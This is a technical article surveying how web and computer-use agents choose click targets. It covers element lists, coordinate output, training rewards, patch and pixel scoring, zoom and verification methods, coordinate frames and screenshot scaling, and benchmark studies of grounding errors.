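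Much of that fall in invalid actions follows from the format, because a model that picks from a list of valid actions can produce an invalid one only by failing to follow the list. The researchers observed that when gpt-5-nano was uncertain, it chose arbitrarily from the list, whereas it had tended to invent actions when it wrote them out. They give no rate for the arbitrary choices, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement was real. Elsewhere they describe an agent that took a valid but wrong action. It needed to filter by the Safety department, but it clicked a button marked "Safety" and arrived at a page about the company's safety practices.

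The same caution applies to any count based on error messages. Enomoto and colleagues counted an action as a grounding error only if Playwright raised an exception. Their count would miss an agent that clicked the header's Search button instead of the flight form's.

Before clicking, a program can catch some of these mistakes by comparing the element it looked up with the model's description. If the description is "the Search button in the flight form" but the element is a Search button in the header, the program can return both to the model and ask again. This works only if the model writes a description first and the program keeps enough context to tell the buttons apart.

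The program can also report what the agent clicked. When a click changes nothing, Han's program tells the model which element was under the click and whether it was clickable. A program that uses numbers already has this information and could return it after every click. Feedback given only when nothing changes would miss a click on the header's Search button, which does change the page. But Han found that accurate feedback alone didn't change the model's behaviour, and added firm limits on how often the model could use certain actions.

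### When nothing in the list fits

Sometimes the agent shouldn't choose any of the elements it has been given, and Röder and colleagues show that models handle this poorly. Their version of SeeAct divides each page into sections and processes each one separately. In one setting, the model received a lettered list of the section's elements before deciding what to do, and could answer "None" if the section had nothing useful. The six models tested still proposed an average of 3.91 actions per five sections, most of them plausible but unnecessary.

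The models proposed an action in roughly 78% of sections with the list and 63% without it (about 2.5 of every four sections), although a step normally needs only one action on the whole page. Röder and colleagues say this happens because the list pushes the model towards the best available option, and because a model shown only one section has no evidence that the real target is in another.

Another model call then chose among the proposals. It was right 73.1% of the time with two proposals and 56.0% with four. Some choices marked wrong were reasonable alternatives that the dataset doesn't accept, but the extra proposals still made the final choice harder. An agent that considers the whole page before choosing an action avoids much of this difficulty.

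*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* recommends letting the agent signal uncertainty or ask for a new plan instead of requiring an action on every turn. Adding such an option to the prompt may not be enough. GPT-4V invented labels even though it could have answered "NA", and the models Röder and colleagues tested also had the option to answer "None". Builders can check whether their agent uses the option by removing the target from some lists and counting how often the agent still returns a number. The program also has to respond when the agent declines to choose, for example by scrolling, supplying a longer list or letting the model search the page.

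## Producing a click point in screen coordinates

An agent that outputs a click point doesn't need a list of elements, so it can click a shape on a canvas or an icon that the page's code doesn't name. But it has to turn a screenshot and a description, such as "the Search button in the flight form", into the x and y coordinates of a point inside the correct element's bounding box.

An image encoder cuts the screenshot into small squares called patches and turns each one into a token. The language model processes these tokens, rather than individual pixels, along with the words of the description. OpenAI says its recent models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so the airline page, at 1440 by 900 pixels, takes 45 × 29, or 1,305, patches. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) advises developers to put the description before the screenshot so that the model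 has the target description available while it processes the image.

### Coordinates written as text

In the simplest method, the model writes the point as ordinary text, such as click(x=0.722, y=0.484), one token at a time, and a program reads the numbers from the answer. Training uses next-token prediction. Given a screenshot and a description, the model learns to assign a high probability to each successive token of the annotated answer. Any model that accepts images and writes text can learn this without changes to its design.

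SeeClick and UGround, both from 2024, improved this method mainly through better training data. According to *MHVF* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), SeeClick added a round of training specifically for grounding, on automatically collected examples. For UGround, Gou and colleagues built a pipeline to synthesise varied examples on a large scale. Newer models perform much better than both.

Next-token training doesn't account for how far a wrong coordinate is from the correct one. The correct x for the flight form's button is 0.722 of the page width. An answer of 0.712 lands at pixel 1025, well inside the button, while 0.792 lands at pixel 1140, which is 40 pixels past its right edge. Each answer has one wrong digit, so if every digit is a separate token, the training penalises both equally.

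*GUI-Actor* (2025), a paper on an alternative method, adds two objections. Training on a single annotated point penalises a model for clicking elsewhere on the same button, even though that click would work. The image patches are also much coarser than the coordinates the model has to write, so it must infer a pixel position from less precise visual information.

### Rewards for landing inside the box

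Reinforcement learning can score the place where the click lands instead of the digits. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the better answers more likely. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, use a reward that an earlier model, SE-GUI, introduced:

- inside the box: reward = 1 + (1 − d_centre / d_max)²
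- outside the box: reward = 1 − d_edge

Here d_centre is the distance from the click to the centre of the box, d_max is the distance from the centre to a corner, and d_edge is the distance to the nearest edge. All distances are fractions of the image's width and height. For the flight form's Search button, the formula gives these rewards:

| Click point | Where it lands | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (1040, 436) | Centre of the button | 2.00 |
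| (1090, 436) | Inside, 10 pixels from the right edge | 1.09 |
| (1110, 436) | 10 pixels outside the right edge | 0.99 |
| (1175, 42) | The header's Search button | 0.59 |

The reward drops by almost a whole point as the click moves from the centre of the button to its edge, but by only another tenth of a point when it crosses the edge. This trains the model to aim for the centre, which leaves a margin for error. A click on the wrong button gets the same reward as a click on an empty patch of page at the same distance. *Measure Twice, Click Once* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed bonus for hitting the box to a score that falls smoothly with distance from the centre, so crossing the edge lowers the reward more.

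Zhao and colleagues also discard training examples on which the model's attempts all succeed or all fail, because these examples don't show which attempts the model should repeat.

### Scoring patches and pixels

*GUI-Actor* avoids digits altogether. The model writes its action as usual but puts a placeholder token where the coordinates would go. An added component then compares the model's internal vector for the placeholder, z, with a vector zᵢ for each patch:

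αᵢ = z · zᵢ / √d

aᵢ = exp(αᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ)

Here d is the length of the vectors. The values aᵢ add up to 1 over the screenshot, and a high value means that patch i probably shows the target. Training teaches the model to give equal values to all patches that the target's bounding box touches and zero to the rest, so the whole button counts as the correct answer.

The flight form's button touches 15 of the 32-pixel patches, but most of them also cover something else. The top row of patches overlaps the button by only four pixels. Only three of the 15 patches have their centre inside the button, so a program that clicks the centre of the highest-scoring patch could miss the button even if that patch is one of the 15. Small elements make this worse. On the calendar, one patch covers parts of both 12 June and 13 June and has a single score for them.

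In October 2026, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Seg2Click*, proposed scoring every pixel instead. Their decoder produces a separate score for each position within a patch, 1,024 scores for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. The result is a mask, a map of where a click would work. The target's bounding box supplies the correct mask for training, so the method needs no new annotations. To choose the click point, a program

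- keeps the pixels that score at least 0.5;
- finds the largest connected group among them;
- clicks the average position of the pixels in that group.

The grouping step matters when two regions pass the threshold. If the mask covered both Search buttons, the average position of all its pixels would be in the gap between them. Using only the largest group prevents this, but size is then the only criterion. It would give the correct button here only because the flight form's button, at 5,760 pixels, is larger than the header's, at 3,240.

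Wang and Huang trained all three methods on the same small model and tested them on 1,581 examples from professional software. Seg2Click made 24 more correct clicks than the method that writes coordinates as text, and 77 more than their reproduction of *GUI-Actor*. The text method therefore beat patch scoring by 53 clicks, despite the objections to writing coordinates as text. It may have had an advantage because the base model is from the Qwen3.5 family, which can already write coordinates without extra training.

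### Choosing a patch, then a pixel

*PixelOne* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) chooses the click point in two steps. The model processes the screenshot once, at its original resolution. One component scores every patch against the description and selects the highest-scoring one. A second, smaller component then scores the pixels inside that patch, and the highest-scoring pixel becomes the click point.

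Selecting the highest-scoring pixel can miss the target even when most of the probability falls on it. Tian and colleagues give an example in which ten pixels on the target have a probability of 0.09 each and one pixel beside it has a probability of 0.10. The target holds 90% of the probability, but the click lands beside it. A training method that maximises the target's total probability would treat this as a good prediction.

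Their remedy is to compare each pixel k on the target with all the non-target pixels v in the same patch:

ℓₖ = log(1 + Σᵥ exp(zᵥ − zₖ))

Here z is a pixel's score before the program converts scores to probabilities, so exp(zᵥ − zₖ) is the ratio of the two pixels' probabilities. In the example, that ratio is 0.10/0.09, or 1.11, so the loss is log 2.11, about 0.75. If training brings the loss for at least one target pixel below log 2 (about 0.69), the sum is less than 1. Every non-target pixel in the patch then scores lower than that target pixel, so the click lands on the target. To avoid choosing one correct pixel in advance, the training applies this loss to the highest-scoring 20% of the target's pixels.

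The guarantee covers only the choice within a patch. To train the choice of patch, Tian and colleagues still maximise the total probability of all the patches that touch the target, so the same kind of miss could happen when the model chooses a patch. If the button's 15 patches had a probability of 6% each, their total would be 90%, but the model would choose a patch elsewhere with 10%.

PixelOne learns partly from a slower model that searches for the target. This teacher divides the screenshot into a 4 by 4 grid, chooses among the rows and columns, and keeps the two best cells. It enlarges each one, divides it into an 8 by 8 grid, and then repeats the process once. On the airline page, the final cells would measure about 6 by 4 pixels. PixelOne starts from the teacher's weights and learns to match its probabilities on the examples where the teacher's click was correct. For each target, the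 teacher needs three passes through the language model and five through the image encoder, while PixelOne needs one of each.

Speed is the clearest advantage of these direct methods. Across the four benchmarks Tian and colleagues ran, their fully trained 4-billion-parameter model took 0.32 seconds per target. GUI-Owl-1.5, a model of the same size that writes coordinates as text, took 1.00 second and was slightly less accurate (79.2% versus 80.6%).

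### Zooming in and moving a cursor

An agent can also spend more time on a click by examining the target again before acting. The usual method is to crop the screenshot around a first guess, enlarge the crop and ask the model to locate the target there. The program then converts the answer back to the full page. If the crop's top left corner is (x₀, y₀), its width and height are w and h, and the model places the target at fractions u and v of the crop, then

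x = x₀ + u × w

y = y₀ + v × h

Suppose the program crops a region of 360 by 225 pixels from the airline page, starting at (720, 400), and enlarges it four times. The calendar's date squares grow from 40 pixels wide to 160. If the model places 12 June at u = 0.306 and v = 0.356, the click point is (830, 480), the centre of that square.

Claude can request an enlarged view itself. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for controlling a whole desktop, describes a zoom tool that takes the corners of a region and returns that region at full resolution. After a zoom, Claude still gives coordinates for the full screenshot, so a program that applied the crop formula to them would click in the wrong place.

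Zooming helps only if the crop contains the target. If the target is in the flight form, a crop around the header's Search button excludes it. Several methods therefore vary where or when they zoom. According to Chen and colleagues, UI-Zoomer takes several predictions, enlarges a region when they disagree or the model has low confidence in them, and sets the crop size based on the uncertainty. MVP makes predictions from several views of the screenshot and clicks the centre of the densest cluster of predicted points.

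In internal tests of Claude 4.6 and 4.7 models, Anthropic found no consistent improvement from cutting a screenshot into tiles and sending them separately, or from drawing a coordinate grid over the screenshot.

Zhao and colleagues' GUI-Cursor instead shows the model where its guess landed. A visible cursor starts in the middle of the screenshot. The model compares the cursor's position with the target and writes a new position, and a program redraws the screenshot with the cursor there. The model can then move the cursor again or output "STOP", which makes the current position the click point. After training, the model finished within two steps in 95% of cases and took more steps for harder targets, such as small elements.

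A reward for the final position alone could teach the model to stop at once without looking at the cursor. Zhao and colleagues therefore deduct points if the model

- stops outside the target;
- reaches the target but ends up outside it;
- finishes farther from the target than its first guess;
- returns to a position it has already tried.

For images larger than 1920 by 1080 pixels, GUI-Cursor makes its first guess on the whole image and then works inside a crop of that size centred on the guess. This saves computation, but the model can't recover if the crop misses the target, because it never receives the full image again.

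The method also relies on the model's ability to judge where the cursor is. Zhao and colleagues tested this by placing a cursor and a box on a plain background and asking models for their relative position. Even a strong base model had difficulty. GUI-Cursor did better, although its training hadn't included the test.

### Proposing several points and checking them

A model's first answer can be wrong even when it would find the target on another attempt. Wang and colleagues found that the right point was often among several samples from the same model. Choosing that point is difficult, and taking the middle of the samples helps little because they tend to scatter. If half the guesses are on 12 June at (830, 480) and half are on 12 July at (930, 520), their average is (880, 500), on neither date.

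The alternative is to mark the proposed points on the screenshot and check them. The method of Chen and colleagues does this with a single model and no extra training:

1. The model predicts the target's location once in the usual way and eight more times with random variation.
2. A program groups nearby predictions and keeps up to four regions.
3. The program enlarges each region, and the model locates the target again.
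4. The program draws a red ring around each new point and asks the model whether the ringed element matches the description. The point's score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No".
5. The program returns to the region with the best score and repeats the procedure there, with six predictions and up to three smaller regions.
6. The agent clicks the point with the highest score from either round.

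In one Mind2Web example, the model was told to select the comparison checkbox for a storage table. The base model clicked the product's picture, while the full procedure found the checkbox. But the procedure can require up to 29 model outputs for one click (1 + 8 + 8 + 6 + 6), though up to seven of these are one-word answers. On Mind2Web, it raised the scores of four of the five models that Chen and colleagues tested by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points and lowered the fifth model's score by 0.8.

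*GUI-Actor* describes a check that needs less computation. The model scores every patch at once, so a single pass produces several candidate points. A second, smaller model examines up to 20 of them in order, each marked with a red circle, and the program accepts the first one that passes a confidence threshold. The second model's training data includes correct points, random wrong points and the centres of other elements on the same screenshot. The last group matters most for a web agent, which is far more likely to click the header's Search button by mistake than a blank part of the page.

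Wang and colleagues found that untrained models could reject random points but had trouble rejecting the plausible wrong points that a grounding model tends to produce. They therefore trained one model to both propose points and judge them. The model writes several points in a single answer, a program draws a numbered marker on each, and the model ranks the markers. The markers are similar to set-of-mark's numbered labels, but they identify the model's own guesses instead of elements from the DOM.

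During this training, the model earns a reward for spreading its points out, but the reward has little weight at first and gains weight as the model's rankings improve. Without this schedule, the model might learn to scatter its points before it can locate the target or recognise the best point.

### Coordinate frames

Two numbers specify a point only if the program knows their scale, which is called the coordinate frame. Makers of current models use different ones. Take a button at (1260, 45) on a page of 1440 by 900 pixels, and assume that the program sends the screenshot at exactly that size:

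| Model | Coordinate frame | The button's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Pixels of the screenshot | (1260, 45) |
| OpenAI's models | Pixels of the screenshot | (1260, 45) |
| Gemini | A grid from 0 to 1000 on each axis | (875, 50) |
| Aguvis, an open model | Fractions from 0 to 1 | (0.875, 0.05) |
| GUI-Cursor, built on open models | Pixels of the image | (1260, 45) |

All of these frames start at the top left corner. Open models have no common convention, as the last two rows show, so a builder has to check the frame for each model. The frame may also change between versions of the same tool. In Anthropic's earlier computer use tools, the developer declared a display size and Claude returned coordinates in pixels of that display. The current version doesn't accept a declared size, and the coordinates are in pixels of the screenshot.

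To convert a point to the page's own pixels, the program multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of the page's size to the frame's size:

x on the page = x from the model × (page width / frame width)

y on the page = y from the model × (page height / frame height)

Gemini's frame is 1000 wide and 1000 high. The button's x is therefore 875 × 1440/1000 = 1260, and its y is 50 × 900/1000 = 45. The sample code in Google's *Computer use* does this calculation before it passes the point to Playwright. The two ratios differ because the page isn't square, so a program that used the width for both axes would get y wrong.

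One step on the 0 to 1000 grid is 1.44 pixels across and 0.9 pixels down on this page, so the rounding error is tiny. The centre of the flight form's Search button, at (1040, 436), becomes (722, 484) on the grid. Google's code converts that back to (1039, 435) because it drops fractions of a pixel. The click lands one pixel left of and one pixel above the centre of a button 120 pixels wide and 48 high.

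The program also has to account for the area the frame covers. Anthropic's browser tool uses the viewport, while its computer use tool uses the whole display, including the browser's tabs and address bar. If the browser window fills the screen and those bars take up the top 90 pixels, the button at (1260, 45) on the page is at (1260, 135) on the display. Developers can give Claude both tools in one request, so the program has to check which tool a point came from before clicking.

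OpenAI's models can return a click as a structured action with x and y values. For GPT-6 Astra, though, OpenAI recommends letting the model write code that controls the mouse. The click point then appears in the script, and OpenAI's sample instructions specify screenshot coordinates there too.

### Resized screenshots

Large screenshots often have to shrink before the model can process them, and a pixel frame shrinks along with the image. Anthropic's sample code limits a screenshot to 1,568 pixels on its longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. The 1440 by 900 page is short enough but has 1.296 million pixels, so the code multiplies both sides by

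√(1,150,000 / 1,296,000) ≈ 0.942

and sends an image of 1356 by 847 pixels. The button at (1260, 45) now appears at about (1187, 42). When Claude returns that point, the program divides it by 0.942 and recovers the original position to within a pixel.

The image size limits depend on the model. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, accepts images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 3.75 million pixels in total, so it can receive the same page at full size.

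Developers should do this resizing themselves. Anthropic's earlier tool let the API silently shrink images that were too large, leaving the program with no record of the change. The current tool rejects them with an error. OpenAI recommends the "original" setting, which normally keeps the screenshot at its own size, and advises against "low" and "high" for computer use because they may resize it. With GPT-6 Astra, the API still shrinks images with a side longer than 65,535 pixels, and then rejects any that need more than 30,000 patches.

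Ordinary pages are far below both limits, but larger screenshots use more tokens. A 3840 by 2160 screenshot takes 8,160 patches, about six times as many as the airline page. Developers can scale screenshots down to save tokens, and OpenAI reports good results at 1440 by 900 and 1600 by 900.

Shrinking a screenshot removes detail that correct coordinate conversion can't restore. In Anthropic's example, a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 by 2160 display is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 by 720 screenshot. The company suggests cropping to the relevant part of the screen before shrinking it, enlarging the page in the browser, or using the keyboard for very small targets. It also advises keeping the screen's original proportions, since squeezing a wide screen into a squarer image distorts the elements.

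### High-density displays

Some displays use several physical pixels for each pixel in the browser's layout. On a Mac with a Retina display, the ratio is usually 2. The browser still measures the airline page as 1440 by 900 and takes clicks in those units, but a screenshot may measure 2880 by 1800. A model that answers in screenshot pixels would place the button at (2520, 90), and the program has to halve both numbers. Gemini's answer would still be (875, 50), because a grid from 0 to 1000 doesn't depend on the size of the image.

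The simplest precaution is to capture the screenshot in the browser's own units. Playwright's *Screenshots* lists this as the default for its screenshot tool, with physical pixels as an option. The operating system's screenshot tools may not offer that choice.

Resizing and pixel density can also combine. If the program shrinks the 2880 by 1800 screenshot to 1356 by 847, the scale factor is 0.471 and Claude again places the button at about (1187, 42). Dividing 1187 by 0.471 gives an x of 2520 in physical pixels, which the program must still halve. It can avoid this extra step by multiplying x by the ratio of the page's width to the width of the image it sent. Here, 1187 × 1440/1356 is about 1260, and the same method works whatever the size of the original screenshot.

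## Errors when the agent gives coordinates

A label that isn't in the list can raise an error, but almost any pair of numbers is a valid click, so a wrong click point lands somewhere else on the page. Anthropic therefore advises developers to log the full transcripts and draw the predicted clicks on the screenshots. One miss is hard to interpret, but twenty or thirty usually form a pattern that depends on the cause. For example, a wrong coordinate frame shifts every click, while misses on small targets scatter closely around them.

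As with numbered labels, the log must include the model's description of its target. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how agents fail, counts a miss as a grounding error only if the model's reasoning identifies the right target. The study accepts repeated clicks on the right area that leave the screen unchanged as one sign of a grounding error. This sign can mislead, because a disabled or slow button produces the same log even if the click point is correct.

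### Answers in the wrong coordinate frame

Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *PointerBench*, gave models 1,500 tasks, each with a screenshot of 1024 by 768 pixels. The prompt asked for pixel coordinates and told the models not to return normalised ones. Some models mostly answered on a grid from 0 to 1000 anyway. Sacco and colleagues scored three of them twice, first on the numbers as given and then after converting those numbers to pixels:

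| Model | As answered | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.1% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 1.5% | 31.9% |

For comparison, the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 83.2%, and clicking the centre of every screenshot scored 0.3%.

On a 1024 by 768 screenshot, coordinates on a 0 to 1000 scale are close to pixel coordinates horizontally but differ a lot vertically. A target 30 pixels from the top has a y of 39 on that scale, and a click at pixel 39 may still hit it. A target 600 pixels down has a y of 781, which is below the bottom of the image. If the coordinates aren't converted to pixels, clicks can therefore hit targets near the top and miss almost everything else.

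A score near zero may mean that a model can't find elements, or that the program is misreading good answers. The three models look equally bad before conversion, but afterwards they are 46 points apart. The converted score is therefore the better one for choosing a model. The raw score is better for judging a finished agent, because an agent that skips the conversion will miss nearly every click. Sacco and colleagues keep the raw scores as their official results for that reason.

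The same problem affects comparisons between models. Sacco and colleagues tested specialised grounding models with each model's own prompt and coordinate frame, and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 50.7%. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, tested with the common prompt, scored 2.1%. They don't report a score for the larger model with converted coordinates, but its frame probably explains the low result.

The simplest remedy is to ask each model for coordinates in the frame it already uses. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on Android screenshots, uses a 705 by 1567 frame for Claude, the screenshot's actual pixels for GUI-Owl and UI-TARS, and a 1000 by 1000 grid for all other models.

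Silent resizing causes similar errors. In *GUI-Primitives*, Jahin and Parvez (2026) found that model providers had shrunk large screenshots and that the models had given coordinates for the smaller images. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of 1,581 tasks in professional software, the researchers had to rescale 1,297 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and about 1,500 of GPT-5's. The mismatch also made another problem look worse. Before rescaling, GPT-5 seemed to click almost the same point for opposite instructions in 41% of the pairs it failed. After rescaling, the figure was 24%, probably because the smaller images had squeezed all its clicks closer together.

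A wrong scale makes clicks miss by an amount proportional to the target's distance from the top left corner. Suppose a program shrinks the airline page to 0.942 of its size and doesn't convert the agent's coordinates back. Clicks meant for the header's Search button land 68 pixels too far left and 2 pixels too high, while those meant for the flight form's button land 60 pixels too far left and 25 pixels too high.

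A wrong origin produces a constant offset instead. If the program treats a point on the page as a point on the whole display, and the browser's bars take up the top 90 pixels, every click lands 90 pixels too high. Anthropic groups all consistent offsets together, but clicking two known buttons far apart is enough to distinguish these cases. This test is worth running first because it takes minutes and the repair is usually one line of code.

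### Clicks on another element

Once the frame is right, most misses land on another element. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConClick*, collected 161,640 predictions from ten open models on five datasets, and used a detector to identify what was under each wrong click. Depending on the dataset, 74% to 88% of the wrong clicks hit another element, compared with about 23% to 39% expected from random clicks.

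Zhang and colleagues also sorted the misses by distance. They called a miss "near" if it fell in a rectangle centred on the target and three times as wide and high, and "far" otherwise. For 12 June on the airline page, the rectangle extends 60 pixels from the centre in each direction, so a click on 11 June is near and a click on 12 July is far. Far clicks on other elements were the largest group for every model on every dataset, so most misses look more like choosing the wrong button than poor aim. For a 16-pixel icon, though, a click just over 24 pixels from the centre can count as far, so the group probably includes some poor aim too.

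Different models often clicked the same wrong element. This happened in 55% to 79% of the examples that at least two models got wrong. Asking a second model to confirm a click is therefore a weaker check than it seems, because both may choose the same wrong element.

Training can reduce these errors, though less than the overall gain in accuracy suggests. To stop Qwen3-VL-8B from confusing elements, Zhang and colleagues trained it to score each target above an element that other models had mistaken for it. Its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 54.7% to 66.0%, but training on the same number of ordinary examples had already raised it to 59.9%. Most of the improvement came from fewer clicks on the background, which fell from about 11.5% to 3.7% of all predictions. Clicks on wrong elements fell only from 33.8% to 30.3%.

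When an agent clicks the wrong element, Anthropic suggests describing the intended element more specifically, for example as "the blue Submit button in the bottom-right of the form".

Some clicks that look like misses still work. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) carried out clicks that had landed outside the box marked as correct, and between about a fifth and a third had the same result as clicking the target. The click might have landed on a checkbox's label, for example, or on a duplicate of the right link. Evaluators should therefore check what a click did before looking for the cause of an error.

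### Near misses on small targets

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GlassGround*, measured how screenshot size affects accuracy on phone screens. Ten open models found the target in 94.8% of ordinary screenshots on average, but in only 85.4% when the researchers shrank the same screenshots. The instructions and content were unchanged, so the drop came from size alone. A second attempt on an enlarged crop around the first guess raised the average back to 92.2%.

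Anthropic reports that Claude 4.6 and 4.7 models click buttons, text fields and ordinary menu items reliably at suitable screenshot sizes. Most of the difficulty is with checkboxes, dropdown arrows and small toggles. Anthropic suggests starting with screenshots of 1280 by 720 pixels for the 4.6 models and 1920 by 1080 for Opus 4.7, and avoiding anything below 960 by 540.

A model can also miss a small icon because it doesn't know what the icon means. Icons made up 38% of the targets in PointerBench's professional software but 57% of the failures among four leading models. If the model hits the icon when shown an enlarged crop, the problem was probably size, but if it clicks a different icon in the crop, the problem is more likely to be recognition.

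Asking the model the same question several times also helps to identify the kind of error. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) distinguishes models that waver between several plausible targets from models with a positional bias, and attributes the bias to the mismatch between image patches and pixel coordinates. If repeated answers scatter around the checkbox, the model has found it but can't place the click precisely. If they split between 12 June and 12 July, the description or the model's reading of it is ambiguous.

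### Clicks on the reference object

An agent often describes an element by its position relative to another, as in "the button to the right of Save". The model may then click Save itself. GUI-Primitives tests this with 497 pairs of instructions. Both instructions in a pair use the same screenshot and the same reference object, but the relation changes, for example from "left of" to "right of", so the correct target changes too. The seven relations are

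- left or right;
- above or below;
- inside or outside a panel;
- in the same row or the same column;
- nearest or farthest;
- first or second in a list;
- visible or partly covered.

Jahin and Parvez tested 19 models on 994 items. A program drew the screenshots for 704 of the items, and the rest come from real software. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, clicked the right element 31% of the time.

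They sorted the failures into overlapping types. One arises only when researchers add labels to the screenshot. The other five are:

| Error type | How often |
|---|---|
| Click on or near the reference object | 28% of Opus 4.7's failures, 21% of GPT-5's |
| Almost the same click for both instructions in a pair | 25% of the pairs Opus 4.7 failed, 24% for GPT-5 |
| A fixed default point | Llama 3.2 11B answered (0, 0) on 46% of items |
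| Click on the other element of the pair | Roughly as common as a correct click for inside/outside and visible/covered, rarer for the rest |
| Answer in the wrong coordinate frame | Most ScreenSpot-Pro answers from Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, before correction |

The count for reference objects is probably somewhat high because it includes any miss within one diagonal of the reference object's box, and in a crowded toolbar that area also covers other buttons.

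Misinterpreting words like "left" explains only a small part of these failures. Most clicks, 60% to 92% depending on the relation, hit neither element in a left/right or above/below pair. When a click did hit one of the two, it hit the correct one about 90% of the time.

On the real screenshots, 96% of clicks hit neither, and several models scored zero. Jahin and Parvez attribute this mainly to models failing to locate the elements, and partly to small targets. They corrected for the frames they knew about, but an undetected frame error would also produce zeros across several models. The figures for the real screenshots therefore need more caution than the rest.

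### Changed wording and changed layout

Better evidence for web pages comes from Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*. They took 390 steps from Mind2Web and rendered each page in four versions: the original, one with different styles and button orders, one at 70% zoom, and one with smaller text. They also wrote two instructions for each step. One named the target directly, as in "Click on 'Submit' button", and the other gave only its position relative to the nearest element it could interact with, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". All three models they tested have 7 billion parameters and build on Qwen2.5-VL. On the original pages, the results were:

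| Model | Target named | Position only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | 92.8% | 65.8% | 27.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% | 45.0% | 41.9 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% | 35.0% | 56.0 points |

An agent would rarely lose this much in practice, because it can give both the name and the position. But the results show that these models depend heavily on the name, which makes unnamed icons and duplicate buttons risky. "The Search button in the flight form" is probably a safer description than "the button to the right of the date field", because it names the target and doesn't mention a neighbouring element that the model could click by mistake.

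Asking the models to reason before answering helped Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS-1.5 with the position-only instructions, but it made GTA1 worse on both kinds of instruction. Specialised training did not always help either. UI-TARS-1.5 is built on Qwen2.5-VL and had much more training on software screens, yet it scored ten points lower than Qwen2.5-VL when given only a position. Further training on altered pages, with a method that changes only a tiny share of the model's weights, lowered its average accuracy.

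Jahin and Parvez found that 15 of their 19 models did better with "left of" than with "right of", while Wang, Sikka and colleagues found higher accuracy for "right". The two studies used different models, pages and instructions, so a builder would need to test the model in use before assuming either bias.

Changes to the page had smaller effects on average. Zooming out to 70% lowered the three models' scores by 3 to 8 points. In some of these failures, the model clicked whatever was now at the target's old position. Such a miss can look like a proportional offset, but a real frame error would affect every click, including those at 100% zoom.

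Across 4,680 comparisons, changing the styles and button orders made 378 correct clicks wrong and 320 wrong clicks correct. About one result in seven changed, but the overall score barely moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A website redesign could therefore break a step that used to work even if the agent's average accuracy stays the same.

Wang, Sikka and colleagues also describe models that click matching text instead of the control it belongs to, such as the words "First Name" instead of the field below them. On a web page, this mistake is harmless if the developer has linked the label to the field, because the browser then moves the cursor into the field anyway. Otherwise, the click does nothing and the agent's next keystrokes go elsewhere.

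### Weak areas of the screen

Some models are worse at clicking in certain parts of the screen. *ScreenHaystack* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mapped these areas by placing icons in three formats at each position of a 40 by 40 grid on ten large screenshots, for a total of 48,000 probes. The target and the instruction stayed the same across positions, so a drop in accuracy was mainly due to position.

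All five models tested were less accurate in some areas of the screen, but those areas differed between models. Qwen3-VL-32B had a weak band near the middle, while GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B were weaker towards the right. Larger models weren't necessarily more consistent across the screen. Accuracy was below 80% in 46% of the grid cells for Qwen3-VL-32B, but in only 8% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

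Li and colleagues then took each model's worst fifth of the grid and checked whether it predicted errors on ScreenSpot-Pro. Accuracy averaged 11.3 points lower for targets inside these areas. Those targets could have been harder for other reasons, so they also moved the same targets by shifting each whole screenshot, with whatever left one edge reappearing at the opposite edge. Moving targets into a weak area lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving them out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that didn't take a target across the boundary changed accuracy by less than one point, so the shifting itself was not the cause.

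One likely cause is uneven training data. When Li and colleagues removed one region of the screen from a synthetic training set, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 77.4% on a test covering the whole screen. Adding examples in that region raised the score to 94.1%. Gaps in training data can therefore create weak areas, but the data behind most leading models is private, so outsiders can't check it for gaps. With real training data, moving examples into the weak areas raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 59.5% to 61.5%. Moving them at random raised it to 60.4%, so targeting the weak areas added only about one point.

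A simpler option for a web agent that misses a button near the bottom of the screen is to scroll the button to the middle and try again. This tests whether the agent clicks less accurately near the bottom, and it may also solve the problem.

### Absent and hidden targets

A model that must always return a point will return one even if the target isn't on the screen. *Exposing and Evaluating Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, a 2026 paper, introduces a benchmark for such errors. It distinguishes "confusion", in which the model selects a similar element, from "fabrication", in which it gives plausible coordinates for an element that doesn't exist. If the flight form hasn't loaded, a click on the header's Search button is confusion, and a click on the blank space where the form usually appears is fabrication.

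Builders can let the model decline to choose a location. The prompt in *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) defines a null click for tasks that can't be done on the current screen. *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system that turns video tutorials into training data, adds a true-or-false field for whether the target is present and sets the point to (0, 0) if it is not. The program that carries out the clicks has to intercept these answers, or it will click the top left corner, which on many websites is close to a logo that links to the home page. Jahin and Parvez interpret Llama 3.2's frequent (0, 0) answers as a similar "don't know" response, although nobody had asked the model for one.

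The wording of the prompt affects how often a model declines to give coordinates. The T2T system's first prompt instructs the model to report a target as absent only when it is not visible, and otherwise to give its best guess. A more cautious second pass can then mark the target as absent. A separate model checks uncertain points on a crop of the screenshot.

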